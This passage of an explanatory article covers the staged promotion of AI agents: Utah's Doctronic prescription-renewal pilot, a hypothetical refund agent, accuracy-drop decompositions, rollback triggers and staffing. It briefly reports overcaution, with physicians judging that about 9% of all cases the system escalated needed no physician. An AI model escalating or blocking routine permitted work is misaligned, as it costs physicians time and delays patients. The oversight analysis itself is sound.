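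Besides the count, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promised that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in each stage before the next begins. The letter was a reply to 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state seems to have treated the count as a minimum. About three months after the launch, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the pilot as still in its first stage and too young for firm conclusions. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but neither it nor the letter gives the level Doctronic has to reach.

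Utah's pilot resembles the option of keeping a written rule. In every stage, the system must pass to a physician any request that falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The early record should therefore describe the kind of request the system will later handle alone, as long as the same people use the system and the rule for passing on requests doesn't change.

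That rule could change. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought that 31% of the escalated cases, or about 9% of all cases, hadn't needed a physician. The state says it would like the system to be less overcautious in the long run but isn't rushing. If Doctronic loosened the rule, the system would start deciding cases on which it has no track record, just as the retailer's agent would if a manager raised the $250 limit.

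The agreement rate also depends on which cases are counted. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and 69% of the decisions to pass a case on, or about 85% of all cases. Nonalgorithmic quotes Doctronic's own public figure as 97%. None of these figures measures accuracy. The physicians judged from the information that the system had gathered, and in most of the 9% of renewals they didn't endorse, they may simply have wanted a laboratory result. They would also miss a problem that the system never asked about. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system can see patients' test results or doctors' notes, and who warn that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A refund system that doesn't record blurred photographs has the same weakness.

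Later pilots in Utah also count patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, where physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards, and then at least 10% a month. A plain count is easier to defend there because the pilot covers only eight acne creams and gels. For August AI, which renews prescriptions, the state must give written approval for any reduction in oversight, which is probably a better safeguard than a number. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI's system renews only existing, non-controlled medicines for stable adults. It will start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push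 with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. A good record on those drugs would be weak evidence for the others, so the state should ask for a separate count when August AI adds them.

Monthly spot checks have the same problem with rare cases. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals a month, including 50 for blood thinners, and gets five of the 50 wrong. A 5% random sample would include one of those errors about every four months. A company that samples each segment separately can review all 50 and still keep the total number of reviews small.

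### Splitting a drop into its parts

Suppose the retailer promotes its agent on all of intake, against the advice above, and accuracy falls from 95.4% to 90.1%. The manager wants to know whether the agent has become worse. She can split the fall into a part due to the mix of segments and a part due to lower accuracy within them:

mix part = sum over segments of (share after − share before) × (accuracy before − overall accuracy before)

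within-segment part = sum over segments of share after × (accuracy after − accuracy before)

| Segment | Share of the agent's claims, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Points lost to the mix | Points lost within the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 88.1% → 70.0% | 97% → 97% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 10.6% → 20.0% | 85% → 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| High-value | 1.3% → 10.0% | 70% → 62% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
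| All | | 95.4% → 90.1% | 3.5 | 1.8 |

About two thirds of the fall comes from the change in case mix, and the retailer could have calculated that part from its logs before promotion. Reweighting does not account for the other 1.8 points.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa described this kind of split in 1955 to compare rates between populations. Her method, which weights each part by the average of the two periods, would give 4.1 points for the mix and 1.2 within segments. Both versions are valid because some of the fall happens only when the harder segments grow and the agent does worse on them at the same time, and that overlap can be counted in either part. The weights used here suit a promotion because they make the within-segment part equal the gap between the reweighted forecast of 91.9% and the result. When too many features matter to fit in a table of segments, analysts can use regressions,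 as the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder did separately in 1973 to study pay gaps.

One week is too short to interpret the 1.8 points. Even if the quality team grades every claim and compares the week with thirteen weeks of supervision, the margin of error is about 1.9 points either way. After four weeks it shrinks to about 1.3 points. The part due to case mix is clear almost immediately because it depends mainly on counts.

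A real within-segment drop has at least three possible causes, and each leaves different traces:

| Cause | Claims of the kind clerks used to pass on | Old claims, rerun with the current version | Drafts saved during supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks had kept the harder claims in each segment | Accuracy as before | As good as before | As good as the final refunds |
| Reviewers had been correcting the agent | Accuracy falls | As good as the old drafts | Worse than the final refunds |
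| The agent, its instructions or its tools have changed | Accuracy falls | Worse than before | As good as the final refunds |

To use the first column, the retailer needs the list of features from its interviews with clerks before promotion. The agent still gets 85% right on the 80 ambiguous claims a week that clerks would have passed to it, and 77% on the 120 they would have kept. For high-value claims, it gets 70% and 61% right. This pattern suggests that the segments now include harder claims. If accuracy had fallen equally on both kinds, the manager would look at the review and the version instead.

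Grading the agent's saved drafts shows how much reviewers had contributed to its measured accuracy. Suppose the 85% for ambiguous claims came from refunds that clerks had released, and grading the original drafts gave 80%. The agent would then be doing as well as before promotion, and the five-point drop would come from losing the clerks' corrections.

The rerun needs the same precautions as a shadow replay and the same graders as before. The agent's accuracy may have fallen for more than one reason, and customers may also have changed. If clerks still handle a random sample of claims and their accuracy has fallen too, that would suggest the claims have got harder or the graders stricter.

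### Clerks who go on choosing

Staff sometimes keep taking hard cases after the agent is formally promoted. A clerk can assign a claim to herself if the system lets her, or tell a regular business customer to email her directly. The agent then looks more accurate than it will once she stops.

Suppose the clerks still keep half of the ambiguous and high-value claims they used to keep before promotion. The agent now handles 895 claims and gets about 92.5% right. The manager sees a smaller drop than the forecast in her file and concludes the forecast was too pessimistic. Months later, two clerks leave or move to other work. Accuracy falls to 90.1%, and she starts looking for a fault in the latest version of the agent.

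She can catch this by checking the agent's coverage of each segment every week after promotion. The agent should get every claim except those from customers who ask for a person. In this example it handles only 70% of ambiguous claims and 55% of high-value ones, so someone is still choosing which claims it gets. As before promotion, she has to count claims from all intake rather than from the agent's log.

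If the practice is simply forbidden, clerks may carry on without logging it. It works better to ask which claims they are still keeping, and then either write a rule for those claims or test the agent on them.

### Rollback triggers for each segment

A rollback trigger is a result, agreed before promotion, that requires the company to return some work to people. Utah's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but sets no error rate at which it would do so. Without a trigger, a manager who has to decide during a bad week will be under pressure to wait for another week of data.

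Each segment needs its own trigger because one trigger for the whole queue is a poor safeguard. If the agent's accuracy on high-value claims fell from 62% to 42%, overall accuracy would drop by only two points, about as much as it can move by chance in a week, but the extra errors would cost $100,000 a week.

For routine claims, the quality team might grade 100 a week and expect three errors at 97% accuracy. If the retailer rolls back at eight or more errors in a week, chance alone will trigger a rollback about once in two years. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the retailer would roll back in only about one week in four, so it could take several weeks to respond. That delay is acceptable when each error costs $50, and grading more claims would shorten it.

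For high-value claims, a rollback trigger can't replace review before payment, because a single mistake is so expensive. Suppose the retailer had promoted the agent on these claims, expecting it to match the clerks' 90%. By the same reasoning, the retailer would roll back at 18 errors in 100 claims. An agent that gets 62% right makes its eighteenth error after about 47 claims, so a running count would stop it by the middle of the first week rather than at the end. By then the errors would have cost $90,000.

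Some errors surface late, so the rollback trigger should use claims that people have graded rather than complaints. The retailer should also decide in advance what a rollback involves. Usually it would return one segment to clerks, or put it back under review, while the agent continues with the rest.

### Keeping enough people to take claims back

Returning a segment to clerks works only if there are clerks. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a mathematical model of a service desk in which a chatbot tries every case first and people handle the ones it fails to resolve. The people can keep up only if the following sum, over all types of case, doesn't exceed their available time:

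share of arrivals × chance that the chatbot fails × average time a person needs

Otherwise the backlog keeps growing, no matter how the company schedules the work. The paper contains proofs and simulations but no data from a real desk.

For the retailer, the formula shows how a record built on easy claims leads to cutting too many staff hours. From 95.4% accuracy and an average of 9.2 minutes a claim, a manager would expect 46 failures a week and about 7 hours of work for people. But with 21 routine, 40 ambiguous and 38 high-value failures, most of them slow to handle, the work comes to about 25 hours. If she keeps one clerk for 20 hours a week, the desk is about 60 hours behind after three months. The calculation also depends on the chatbot's failures going straight to a person. The retailer's agent may pay the wrong sum without anyone noticing, and the claim then comes back later from an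 annoyed customer.

Rolling back takes much more time than that. If the retailer returned all ambiguous and high-value claims to clerks, they would need 83 hours a week. A company that has cut its desk to 25 hours can't do that, even if its triggers require it, and new clerks won't know the exceptions the old ones learned. The retailer should therefore keep the clerks who took the hard claims at least until the agent has handled enough of those claims to meet the standard in its file. Meanwhile, they can settle a random share of the hard claims, which keeps them in practice and gives the retailer a current figure to compare the agent with.
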